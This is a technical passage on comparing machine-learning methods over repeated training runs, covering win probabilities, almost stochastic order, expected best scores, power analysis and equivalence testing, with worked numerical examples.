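*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) used the probability of improvement to check published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. The developers of one algorithm had presented it as better than an earlier one, but it had only a 40–50% chance of beating the earlier one on a randomly chosen game. The paper also points out that the measure cannot distinguish an algorithm that improves every score by 1% from one that doubles every score.

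P(A>B) can also fail to rank three or more methods, because each can beat the next in a cycle. Suppose method X scores 90.2, 90.4 or 90.9, Y scores 90.1, 90.6 or 90.8, and Z scores 90.3, 90.5 or 90.7, each with equal probability. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of nine pairings.

### A decision rule based on wins

Bouthillier and colleagues turned P(A>B) into a rule for deciding whether A is better. The researcher trains A and B in pairs, preferably with the same data split for both runs of a pair, and calculates the share of pairs that A wins. Resampling the pairs with replacement gives a 95% bootstrap interval for this share. The researcher concludes that A is better if the interval meets two conditions:

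- The lower bound is above 0.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Bouthillier and colleagues call such a result significant.
- The upper bound is above 0.75, so the data are compatible with A winning at least three quarters of the time. They call this meaningful.

They tested the rule on simulated scores drawn from normal distributions with the standard deviations measured in their five tasks. They shifted the means so that the true P(A>B) ranged from 0.4 to 1. A false negative here means missing an improvement with a true P(A>B) above 0.75.

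| Method of comparison | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | About 10% | About 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | Below 5% | About 90% |
| P(A>B) rule with 50 pairs | About 5% | About 30% |

The rule achieved these rates even when all runs shared the settings from a single hyperparameter search. When each run had its own search, the rule performed nearly as well as an ideal test that uses the true variances.

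### What the rule establishes

An upper bound above 0.75 does not show that P(A>B) reaches 0.75. If A wins 33 of 50 pairs, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.52 to 0.78, so the improvement counts as significant and meaningful under the rule, although the best estimate of P(A>B) is 0.66. To show that P(A>B) is above 0.75, the *lower* bound would have to be above 0.75, which takes about 43 wins in 50.

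The second condition makes no difference in experiments of this size, because with 50 pairs or fewer, any result whose lower bound is above 0.5 also has an upper bound above 0.75. The rule is then just a significance test of whether A wins more than half the time. The second condition starts to exclude results only at roughly 60 pairs or more, when the interval is narrower.

The rule is also unreliable with very few runs. If A wins all five pairs, every resample contains only wins, so the interval has no width and A counts as better under the rule. When the runs have no natural pairing, Bouthillier and colleagues pair them at random. Of the 120 ways to pair the ten scores, 36 give A five wins. The same scores would therefore lead to a verdict for A 30% of the time and no verdict otherwise. Bouthillier and colleagues do warn that this bootstrap suits values of P(A>B) below 0.95, and they recommend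 29 runs. With fewer runs and no natural pairing, it is better to compare every A score with every B score and count the wins, as the Mann–Whitney test does.

Natural pairing changes what P(A>B) means. A shared data split makes paired scores correlate, so the better method wins more consistently. For example, if A leads by half a standard deviation, it wins 64% of the time with independent runs. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, A wins 79% of the pairs, which moves the same lead from below the 0.75 threshold to above it. A paper that reports P(A>B) should state what the runs in each pair shared.

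Comparing averages did poorly because of the threshold used. Bouthillier and colleagues accepted A only if its average lead exceeded 1.9952σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. They chose this number to match the average improvement recorded on Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. For independent runs, a lead of that size corresponds to a P(A>B) of 0.92, so the rule based on averages required a much larger lead than the rule based on wins.

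With 50 runs of each method, the standard error of the lead is 0.2σ. If A's true lead is 0.95σ (P(A>B) = 0.75), the measured lead will almost never exceed 1.9952σ. Even if the true lead is 1.5σ, the measured lead will exceed that threshold less than 1% of the time. Welch's test on the same runs requires a lead of only about 0.4σ and would detect the 0.95σ lead more than 99% of the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the main problem with comparing averages is the threshold, and that a t-test adjusts it to the variance and the number of runs. In an appendix, they try a threshold derived from the 0.75, which is 0.67σ, a third of the original threshold. The simulation is therefore a good argument against fixed thresholds and single runs, but it gives no reason to prefer counting wins to a t-test.

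### When one method is less reliable

Suppose methods C and D both average 90%, but C has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and D has one of 0.6. The difference between the means is zero, and so is the standardised difference. If the scores are bell-shaped, each method outscores the other half the time. None of these three measures reflects the difference in spread, which may matter a great deal to someone who can do only one training run.

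The Brown–Forsythe test checks whether two methods' scores vary equally. It replaces each score with its distance from the method's median and then compares the average distances. For the ten scores, A's runs lie 0.32 points from their median on average and B's lie 0.24 points from theirs. The test gives a p-value of 0.60, so there is no good evidence that A's scores vary more than B's. Measuring distances from the median makes the test less sensitive to skewed scores than the F test, which compares the variances directly.

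The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of A's runs at or below each possible score with the share of B's, and takes the largest gap. Four of B's five runs but only one of A's score 90.5 or lower, a gap of 0.6. No score gives a larger gap, and the exact p-value is 0.36. With five runs per method, this test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other.

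Neither test shows which method is preferable, but *stochastic order* gives an answer that hardly anyone would dispute. A is stochastically larger than B if A's score is at least as high as B's at every quantile, from the worst runs through the median to the best. The runs of the two methods can then be paired so that A never scores lower than B.

This standard is very strict. If two normal distributions have different standard deviations, neither is stochastically larger, however far apart their means are, because their cumulative distribution functions always cross. Strict order is also impossible to test usefully. *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2017) notes that no valid test of it can do better than one that ignores the data and announces an order at random 5% of the time, because the order can be broken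 by a difference in the extreme tail that is too rare to appear in the sample.

### Almost stochastic order

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) introduced a looser standard to machine learning in *Deep Dominance*. In their example, the usual summaries conflict. A network that labels each word's part of speech was trained thousands of times with different hyperparameters and seeds, using two optimisers, Adam and RMSprop.

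| Word accuracy | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,898 | 1,822 |
| Mean | 92.24% | 91.90% |
| Standard deviation | 6.04 | 9.20 |
| Median | 93.19% | 93.49% |
| Lowest | 17.46% | 14.20% |
| Highest | 95.56% | 95.73% |

Adam has the higher mean, but RMSprop has the higher median. Even with more than 5,000 runs, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the means, because the failed runs make both standard deviations large.

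One way to loosen stochastic order would be to let A's cumulative distribution exceed B's by a small amount everywhere. Dror and colleagues reject this because a method that is slightly worse at every quantile would then count as better. They use del Barrio and colleagues' *violation ratio* instead:

ε = (squared gaps at the quantiles where A is behind) / (squared gaps at all quantiles)

In the exact definition, both parts of the ratio ε are integrals over all quantiles from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0 if A is never behind and 1 if A is never ahead. Swapping the methods gives 1 − ε.

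For two sets of five scores, the calculation is simple. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's scores exceed B's by 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 points. A is never behind, so ε is 0. If A's lowest run had scored 89.7 instead of 90.2, the first gap would have been −0.2, and the ratio would have been:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.49) = 0.03

Squaring gives large gaps a lot of weight. If A's lowest run had collapsed to 69.7, the first gap would have been −20.2 and ε would have been 0.997, almost as if B were better everywhere, even though A would still have been ahead at the other four positions and won 76% of the pairings. The sizes of the gaps can therefore affect ε far more than the share of the distribution in which the other method is ahead, although Dror and colleagues describe the ratio as reflecting that share.

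The ratio also does not measure the size of the lead. If A's distribution has the same shape as B's but lies 0.01 points higher, ε is 0, the same as for a lead of 10 points. A low ratio means that A's advantage is consistent, but the advantage may still be too small to matter.

To allow for chance, the test calculates an upper bound on the true ratio. The program resamples both sets of scores with replacement many times and recalculates the ratio each time. At the 95% level, the bound is:

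upper bound = ε in the original scores + 1.645 × standard deviation of the resampled ratios

The researcher declares A *almost stochastically larger* if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Papers write this bound as ε_min, which is confusing because it is an upper bound. The "min" refers to the smallest threshold at which the test would still declare A better.

### Which threshold?

Dror and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. When they applied the test to 510 comparisons between text-tagging networks from Reimers and Gurevych's experiments, it identified a better method in every one. A rule requiring both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation identified one in 49% of the comparisons, about what one would expect if the standard deviation were unrelated to the mean. Strict stochastic order held in 1% of them.

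Finding a winner in every comparison is not necessarily a strength, because some of the methods may have been practically equal. When scores are normally distributed, a true ratio below 0.5 means only that A has the higher mean, even if the difference is tiny. Ulmer and colleagues simulated comparisons with five runs per method, drawing all the scores from the same normal distribution, and the bound fell below 0.5 in 21.6% of trials. Since this can happen in either direction, the test would find a winner between two identical methods about 43% of the time.

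The same result shows that the bounds in the two directions don't always add up to 1. This contradicts a property that Dror and colleagues cite, which would mean that one method nearly always wins. The ratios computed from the original scores do add up to 1, but each bound adds a margin for chance, so both bounds can be above 0.5. In that case, the test names no winner.

Ulmer and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.2. If scores are bell-shaped and the true ratio is 0.2, the method with the higher mean can still score lower across the lowest third of the quantiles. The table compares their test's error rates at this threshold with those of a one-sided Student's t-test at the 5% level. The false negative rates are for a true difference of a third of a standard deviation.

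| Runs per method | False positives, almost stochastic order | False positives, t-test | False negatives, almost stochastic order | False negatives, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 84.8% | 73.2% |

With more runs, almost stochastic order gives fewer false positives than the t-test but misses more real differences. Ulmer and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff for empirical research, but lowering the t-test's significance level has the same effect. With 20 runs per method, a t-test strict enough to give 2.8% false positives would miss about 81% of these differences, compared with 85% for almost stochastic order. Almost stochastic order therefore has no advantage in error rates when scores are bell-shaped.

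The test is meant to compare distributions of unusual shape, but it needs many runs to do this reliably, because the formula for the bound is only correct in the limit of very large samples. In del Barrio and colleagues' simulations, when one distribution was 1.5 times as wide as the other and the true ratio was 0.01, the test showed that the ratio was below 0.05 in 93% of trials with 1,000 observations per group, but in 32% of trials with 100. When one distribution was twice as wide as the other and the true ratio was exactly at the threshold of 0.01, the test wrongly reported a lower ratio in 18% of trials with 100 observations, rather than the intended 5%.

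A researcher with only ten runs can plot the sorted scores of the two methods against each other. The plot shows where one method is ahead and by how much, while the violation ratio reduces this information to a single number.

With many methods, a single threshold may not produce a consistent ranking. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids the threshold by combining each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranking the model with the lowest result first. The paper also uses a weaker standard, *second-order* dominance, which compares the averages of the worst 10% of scores, the worst 20%, and so on. This standard favours method C over method D in the earlier example, because the two have equal means and C is steadier. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024)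 extended almost stochastic dominance to language models scored on several measures.

### The best score for a given budget

Variation between runs can also be an advantage, because someone who can train many models and keep the best one benefits from a method that occasionally does very well. As Ulmer and colleagues mention, Dodge and colleagues argued in 2019 that papers should report scores in relation to the computing budget. Their measure, the *expected best score*, is the average score of the best model that a researcher would find after a given number of trials.

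If F(x) is the chance that one trial scores at most x, the chance that the best of n independent trials scores at most x is F(x)ⁿ. With N observed scores, sorted from lowest to highest, the expected best of n trials is therefore:

expected best = sum over i of (score i) × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

For A's five scores and a budget of three trials, the weights are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488, and the expected best score is 91.14%. For B it is 90.56%. A's lead grows from 0.48 points with one trial to 0.58 with three, because A's scores are more spread out. The formula's estimate cannot exceed the highest observed score, so it tends to be too low when the budget is close to the number of trials observed.

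The preferred method can change with the budget. In the next table, the steady method averages 90% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the variable method averages 89.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Both score distributions are bell-shaped.

| Number of trials | Steady method | Variable method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.00 | 89.60 |
| 3 | 90.17 | 90.11 |
| 5 | 90.23 | 90.30 |
| 20 | 90.37 | 90.72 |

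The steady method is the better choice for a researcher with three trials, and the variable one is better for a researcher with 20. Adam and RMSprop may be a real example. Adam does better on average with one random configuration, but RMSprop has the higher median and maximum, so it probably overtakes Adam after several configurations.

Using the expected best score assumes that a model that does best in the trials is also better on new data. This is often reasonable for hyperparameters, since a bad learning rate is bad on any sample, but it often fails for seeds, as Jordan found with image classifiers and Reimers and Gurevych found with taggers. An expected best score over seeds may therefore show a gain that disappears on new data.

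A paper also should not compare one method's best score with another's average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, a reinforcement learning algorithm, came from an evaluation procedure that involved taking maximum scores. When they evaluated an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results, although the published comparison had put CURL ahead.

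### The dispute over significance tests

Some researchers would abandon significance tests. Drummond argued in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006) that researchers often misinterpret the tests, and that the tests provide little information even when interpreted correctly. Two different methods almost never have exactly the same mean, so with enough data a test will nearly always find a difference. A small p-value does not show whether that difference is large enough to matter.

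Drummond also objects to how comparisons are designed and published. Researchers often tune their own method carefully and run the baseline with its default settings, and a significance test cannot separate the effect of the new idea from the effect of the tuning. The benchmark data sets are not a random sample of real problems. Journals and conferences favour significant results, so readers get an exaggerated impression of the evidence. Drummond recommends confidence intervals as a first step, and more experiments that explore why a method works. Confidence intervals solve only the problem of size, however, and an unfairly tuned baseline biases them just as much as it biases p-values.

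Another objection is that the test singles out one hypothesis, that of no difference. For the ten scores, Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.09 for a true lead of zero. It gives exactly the same p-value for a true lead of 0.96 points, which is equally far from the observed 0.48. Someone who reports only that A's lead "was not significant" leaves out that the data are just as compatible with a lead of nearly a full point. Intervals at several levels make this visible:

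| Confidence level | Interval for A's lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.13 to 0.83 |
| 95% | −0.10 to 1.06 |

A p-value also depends on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose A wins the first six pairs of runs and loses the seventh. If the researcher planned to run seven pairs, the one-sided p-value is 8/128, or 0.063. If the researcher planned to continue until A's first loss, the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. Critics find it absurd that identical scores can support different conclusions, but the plan does affect how often the procedure goes wrong. A researcher who keeps adding seeds until p falls below 0.05 will report an improvement in far more than 5% of comparisons between equally good methods. Replacing tests with confidence intervals does not remove this dependence on the stopping plan.

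Agarwal and colleagues recommend intervals and effect sizes over significance tests, because the tests divide results into "significant" and "not significant" and both labels are commonly misread. Their advice helps only if readers use the whole interval, since checking only whether it contains zero is a significance test. An interval's accuracy also depends on the method used to compute it. Agarwal and colleagues found that their own bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs.

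Bayesian methods estimate the probability that A is better. People often misread a p-value as this probability. The researcher assigns probabilities to different sizes of A's lead in advance, then uses the scores to update them. Ulmer and colleagues point to a 2017 tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues on comparing classifiers this way. The approach often includes a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences that the researcher considers too small to matter.

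If every possible lead is equally plausible beforehand and differences of up to 0.2 points do not matter, the ten scores give roughly these probabilities:

| Conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is better by more than 0.2 points | 85% |
| The methods are practically equivalent | 13% |
| B is better by more than 0.2 points | 2% |

This is probably the most useful summary for someone choosing a method. Szymański and Gorman (2020) used a similar analysis to rank six part-of-speech taggers on two data sets and three measures. But the probabilities depend on the starting assumptions, especially with five runs per method. A reader who knows that most new methods bring little improvement would assign practical equivalence a probability above 13%. The width of the equivalence region is also a judgement, as it is in non-Bayesian equivalence tests.

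Ulmer and colleagues defend significance tests as one tool for telling real improvements from lucky results. They note that large replication studies failed to confirm many proposed changes to language models and optimisers, and that machine learning researchers still rarely use tests. They accept much of the criticism: tests can be unreliable with very small or very large samples, people misread them, and tests encourage yes-or-no thinking. They also call Bayesian analysis an attractive alternative, but say it often needs more computation and expertise.

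The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Drummond allows that tests may be useful as a safeguard against reading too much into a large effect in a small sample, which is the risk when a paper compares three or five runs. A good report gives the lead in points with its confidence interval and lists all the scores, so that readers can count the wins and see any collapsed runs. Adding a p-value does little harm and may stop someone from announcing a lead that is due to luck. For A and B, the p-value of 0.09, the interval that just includes zero and the 85% probability are all reasons to train more runs before choosing.

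## How many runs are needed?

The p-value of 0.09 for the ten scores of methods A and B leaves open whether A is better. More runs would help, and a *power analysis* estimates in advance how many are needed. It requires the standard deviation of scores between runs (σ), the smallest difference worth detecting (Δ), a significance level (usually 5%), and a power (usually 80%).

### Deriving the formula

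Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods n times, and both have the same standard deviation σ. Each mean has a variance of σ²/n, so the standard error of the lead is:

SE = σ × √(2/n)

If the scores are bell-shaped and σ is known, a two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the lead exceeds 1.96 SE. When the true lead is Δ, the measured lead varies around Δ, and it exceeds Δ − 0.84 SE in 80% of experiments. The power is therefore 80% when that point coincides with the cutoff:

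Δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE

This gives Δ = 2.80 SE. Substituting the expression for SE and solving for n gives:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the factor rises from 15.7 to 21. Because Δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per method, normal formula | Runs per method, t-test |
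|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 252 | 253 |

If the two methods have different standard deviations, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ². For A and B, this sum is 0.302, so detecting a lead of 0.48 points takes 11 runs of each. The 0.48 is an estimate from the first five pilot runs, and if the true lead is half as large, each method needs 42 runs. Setting Δ to the smallest lead that would change someone's choice of method is safer, because that lead does not depend on the pilot scores.

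When runs come in natural pairs, a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores halves the variance of their difference, and so halves the number of runs needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences, then using that estimate in the paired version of the formula.

### Why the formula is too optimistic for few runs

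The normal formula treats σ as known, but Welch's test estimates it from the same runs and uses a higher cutoff to allow for the error. With five runs per method and equal spreads, the lead must exceed 2.31 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the true lead is one standard deviation, the normal formula predicts a power of 35%, but the actual power is 29%. Adding one run per method to the number the formula gives makes up most of this shortfall, although the first row of the table needs two.

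Low power also inflates the leads that reach significance. With five runs per method, a lead must typically be at least 1.46 standard deviations to be significant. If the true lead is one standard deviation, experiments that detect it will therefore usually overstate it by about half or more.

In 2018, Colas and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a t-distribution. For each n, they divided the difference they wanted to detect by its standard error to get the expected value of t. They subtracted this from the test's cutoff and estimated the chance of missing the difference as the share of the t-distribution below the result. They increased n until this chance fell to about 20%.

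Their example uses the two variants of the DDPG algorithm on which Welch's test and the bootstrap disagreed. Five pilot runs of each gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The observed lead was therefore 1,382, with a standard error of 745. If the true lead were the same size, the expected t would be 1.85, just below the cutoff of 1.88, and the test would miss the lead 51% of the time. With ten runs of each, it would miss the lead 19% of the time.

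These figures are for a one-sided test, which can only detect a lead in the direction the researcher predicted. The p-value of 0.1 that Colas and colleagues report for the same pilot comes from a two-sided test. A two-sided test needs about 13 runs of each variant and would miss the lead about 31% of the time with ten.

They also used the difference observed in the pilot as the difference to be detected. Power calculated this way for the pilot's own number of runs adds no information to the p-value, because whenever the observed t is close to the cutoff, the calculated power is close to 50%, whatever the algorithms are. It would have been more informative to calculate how many runs are needed to detect a gain of, say, 500 points, which is 88 runs of each algorithm by the normal formula.

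### How well does a pilot measure the spread?

The number of runs needed is proportional to σ², so an error in σ has a large effect. Colas and colleagues illustrate this with two methods that differ by 0.9 standard deviations. With the correct σ, their calculation gives 17 runs per method. If the pilot estimate of σ is 40% too low, the calculation gives seven runs per method, and the real power is about 46% instead of 80%.

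With five pilot runs, the estimate of one method's σ is at least 40% too low about 16% of the time. The example assumes that both methods' estimates are that low, but a σ estimate from the combined variance of two five-run pilots is that low only about 6% of the time. Still, small pilots underestimate σ more often than they overestimate it. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. In their own example, a pilot of that size would have more runs than the experiment it was meant to plan.

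The next table shows the 95% confidence interval for σ when the pilot's estimate of σ equals Δ, and the formula therefore gives 16 runs. The interval is calculated for normally distributed scores.

| Pilot runs | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs needed at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5 to 620 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
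| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 10 to 34 |

With three pilot runs, the calculation says almost nothing. Even 20 leave more than a threefold range.

A study that trains many configurations more than once can pool the runs to estimate the standard deviation between runs more precisely. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained one configuration of a small language model five times and 15 others twice each. The five runs contribute four degrees of freedom and each pair contributes one, for a total of 19, the same as 20 runs of a single configuration. The estimated standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036. Pooling assumes that the variance between runs is the same for every configuration, and two runs per configuration are too few to confirm this.

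### Seed budgets in recent work

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applied the normal-approximation formula for sample size to language models trained by reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power requires 16 seeds per method. A 3-point gain requires 44, and a 2-point gain requires 99. Verma notes that many published improvements are about 2 points and are based on one to three seeds.

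These counts refer to *true* gains. An *observed* lead of 5 points is significant with about nine seeds per method if the measured standard deviation is also 5 points. The other seven seeds are needed because a true 5-point gain will look smaller in some experiments. Three seeds per method would detect a true 5-point gain only about 16% of the time, although one table caption in the book calls such a gain defensible with three seeds.

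The formula also requires the standard deviation of scores between runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between saved versions of a model within one run, or the uncertainty from the number of test questions. The counts depend on how accurate the estimate of 5 points is. If it came from six runs, the 95% interval for the required number of seeds, calculated as 99, would be about 40 to 590.

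A less variable training procedure needs far fewer runs. Verma found that compressing a model's base weights to four bits cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed in one case from 56 to about seven. But Verma tested each version with only four seeds. With so few, the measured standard deviations would differ at least threefold about 10% of the time even if the two versions were equally variable.

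*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did a similar calculation after three seeds of one configuration gave scores 7.7 points apart. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so 90% power required about 11 seeds per method for the largest effect in the study, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. The team didn't have the resources for either. The 95% interval for the standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed for the largest effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The spread also came from a single low run. If one run in several collapses, scores are not bell-shaped, and even an accurate σ would give only a rough estimate of the number of seeds needed.

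The number of runs needed can differ greatly between measures computed from the same runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* calculated seed budgets for several measures of the gap in error rates between groups of speakers. One is the normalised gap, which is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall rate. Another is the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest.

| Measure | Standard deviation between seeds | Runs to detect a difference of 0.5 | Runs to detect a difference of 1.0 |
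|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 |

The contrast between 1 and 94 comes partly from the units, since a change of 0.5 in the normalised gap is not comparable to a change of 0.5 in a ratio. The entries of 1 also depend on treating σ as known. One run of each system gives no estimate of spread, and a t-test would need three of each to detect a difference of 0.5 in the normalised gap with 80% power.

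The paper describes the 94 runs as "more than anyone will train". That estimate comes from only six runs, so its 95% interval is wide, at about 37 to 560. The counts also depend on the training data. When the researchers increased the data from 460 to 960 hours of speech, the number of runs needed for the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one, so a run count from one set-up may be badly wrong for another.

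Turning a score into a yes-or-no result can also increase the number of runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compares two reinforcement learning agents, one with a memory and one without, trained on a small grid world with the same 30 seeds. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often an agent "acquired" the task, which meant passing a threshold twice in a row, would have taken about a hundred pairs. Chance in the evaluation episodes caused 76% of the variance in whether an agent acquired the task, so evaluating each trained agent more often would help more than training new ones.

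### Showing that two methods perform equally well

A large p-value is not evidence that two methods perform equally well, because training too few models can produce one even when the methods differ. Researchers who want to show that a method that is simpler or needs less compute is as good as an established one commonly compare two or three runs of each, find no significant difference and conclude that the methods perform equally well.

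Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test has the null hypothesis that the methods differ by at least some margin, and the researcher needs evidence against it. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, applied the usual version, *two one-sided tests*, to two ways of training image models, which had to distinguish familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

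Each method had two runs. The standard method scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the new one scored 0.7003 and 0.7155. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. Here it is 0.01.
2. Calculate the lead and its standard error as in Welch's test. The new method leads by 0.0056, with a standard error of 0.0080.
3. Test whether the true lead could be −0.01 or lower. The observed lead is (0.0056 + 0.01)/0.0080 = 1.95 standard errors above that value. With only 1.2 degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is about 0.13.
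4. Test whether the true lead could be +0.01 or higher. The observed lead is (0.01 − 0.0056)/0.0080 = 0.55 standard errors below that value, and the one-sided p-value is 0.33.
5. Declare the methods equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05. Here neither is.

The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the researcher must pass both to claim equivalence. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the lead lies entirely within the margin. In this example the interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The four runs are compatible with equivalence and with an important advantage for either method.

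Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the results, since any two methods count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. For methods A and B, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from 0.02 to 0.94 points, so someone who picked a margin of 1 point after seeing the scores could declare them equivalent. Knopov and Shvai recommend using the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their example, they judged a gain below 0.01 too small to justify adopting a more complicated new method. They acknowledge that this margin was chosen only during the analysis of the original study's results.

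### How many runs certify equivalence?

The number of runs follows from the same reasoning as before. Suppose the true difference is zero and the margin is δ. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the measured lead, so it lies within the margin if the lead is closer to zero than:

δ − 1.645 SE

The lead can miss this range on either side. For 80% power, each side may account for 10% of experiments, and a bell curve has 10% of its area beyond 1.28 standard errors. The researcher therefore needs δ = (1.645 + 1.28) SE, which gives:

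n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ² = 17.1 × (σ/δ)²

In the example, the pooled standard deviation was 0.0080. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gives 17.1 × 0.64 = 10.94, or 11 runs per method. This calculation again treats σ as known. Knopov and Shvai replace the two bell-curve values with values from a t-distribution. For 12 runs per method, the t-values are 1.72 and 1.32, which raises the count to 12.

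With two runs per method, the test had almost no chance of succeeding. If the spreads are equal, the interval extends 2.92 standard errors, or about 0.023, either side of the lead, so even a measured lead of exactly zero would fail. The test can succeed only if the runs happen to land so close together that their spread greatly underestimates σ. In a simulation matched to the observed variance, this happened about 3% of the time.

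The count of 12 also assumes that the methods are exactly equal, which is the easiest case to certify. If the true difference is the observed 0.0056, it is only 0.0044 below the margin. Power with 12 runs then falls to 36%, and reaching 80% takes about 42 runs per method. A narrower margin also requires more runs. If the methods are equal, certifying a margin of 0.005 takes 45 runs of each, while a margin of 0.02 takes about five, the smallest number for which Knopov and Shvai trust their formula.

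Some recent equivalence tests had too few runs for their margins. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared ways of rewarding the individual steps of a language model's work, using three seeds per method and a margin of 3 percentage points fixed in advance. One method scored 2.3 points below its control, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.43. By Knopov and Shvai's formula, even five seeds per method would give 80% power at this margin only if the standard deviation were below about 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which Verma found in similar training, each method would need 49 seeds.

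### Checks on real training runs

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and identical settings. They repeatedly drew two groups of runs and tested them for equivalence. Both groups came from the same method, so the true difference was zero. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.36 points and a long tail of poor runs, the worst of which was 8 points below the median.

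With a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per group and predicts a power of 83%. The test found equivalence in 79% of the draws. With a margin of 1 point, the formula gives 33 runs per group, and the test found equivalence in 80% of the draws. The formula's predictions were much too low for small groups. With the 1.73-point margin and five runs per group, it predicted 12%, but the actual rate was 38%, because five runs seldom include one from the poor tail, and without one the estimated spread is too small.

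An estimate that is too small could also lead the test to declare methods equivalent when they really differ. To check this, Knopov and Shvai shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin. The test wrongly declared equivalence in at most 5.5% of the draws, close to the intended 5%.

The result is reassuring for this distribution, but rare, severe failures are a greater risk. Suppose two methods are equally good except that 5% of the second method's runs collapse by 40 points, which lowers its mean by 2 points. If each experiment uses five runs of the second method, 77% of experiments will include no collapsed run, and the test may then certify a margin of 1 point. Knopov and Shvai advise first checking the individual scores for failed runs, though a short pilot can't rule out a rare failure.

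They also used the 25 MultiBERTs, retrained copies of BERT, on three language tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on MNLI and 6.1 points on RTE, although both involve deciding how one text bears on another. On SST-2, which involves judging the sentiment of film reviews, it was 0.5 points. Certifying a margin of 1 point takes about five runs per method on MNLI and SST-2, but 636 on RTE. Even a margin of 5 points takes 27 runs per method on RTE.

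The next table shows four of their comparisons. The first is between two optimisers for the CIFAR-10 networks, and the others are between two learning rates for the copies of BERT. Each pair of runs shared a seed or a pretrained model.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference, in points | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, optimisers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
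| MNLI, learning rates | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| SST-2, learning rates | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | No | Yes |
| RTE, learning rates | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | No | No |

On MNLI, the interval for the difference between the learning rates excludes zero, so one is better. Its advantage is well under a point, so the two are still equivalent within the 1-point margin. On SST-2, the interval extends past that margin by a hundredth of a point, so the interval is more informative than the verdict on equivalence.

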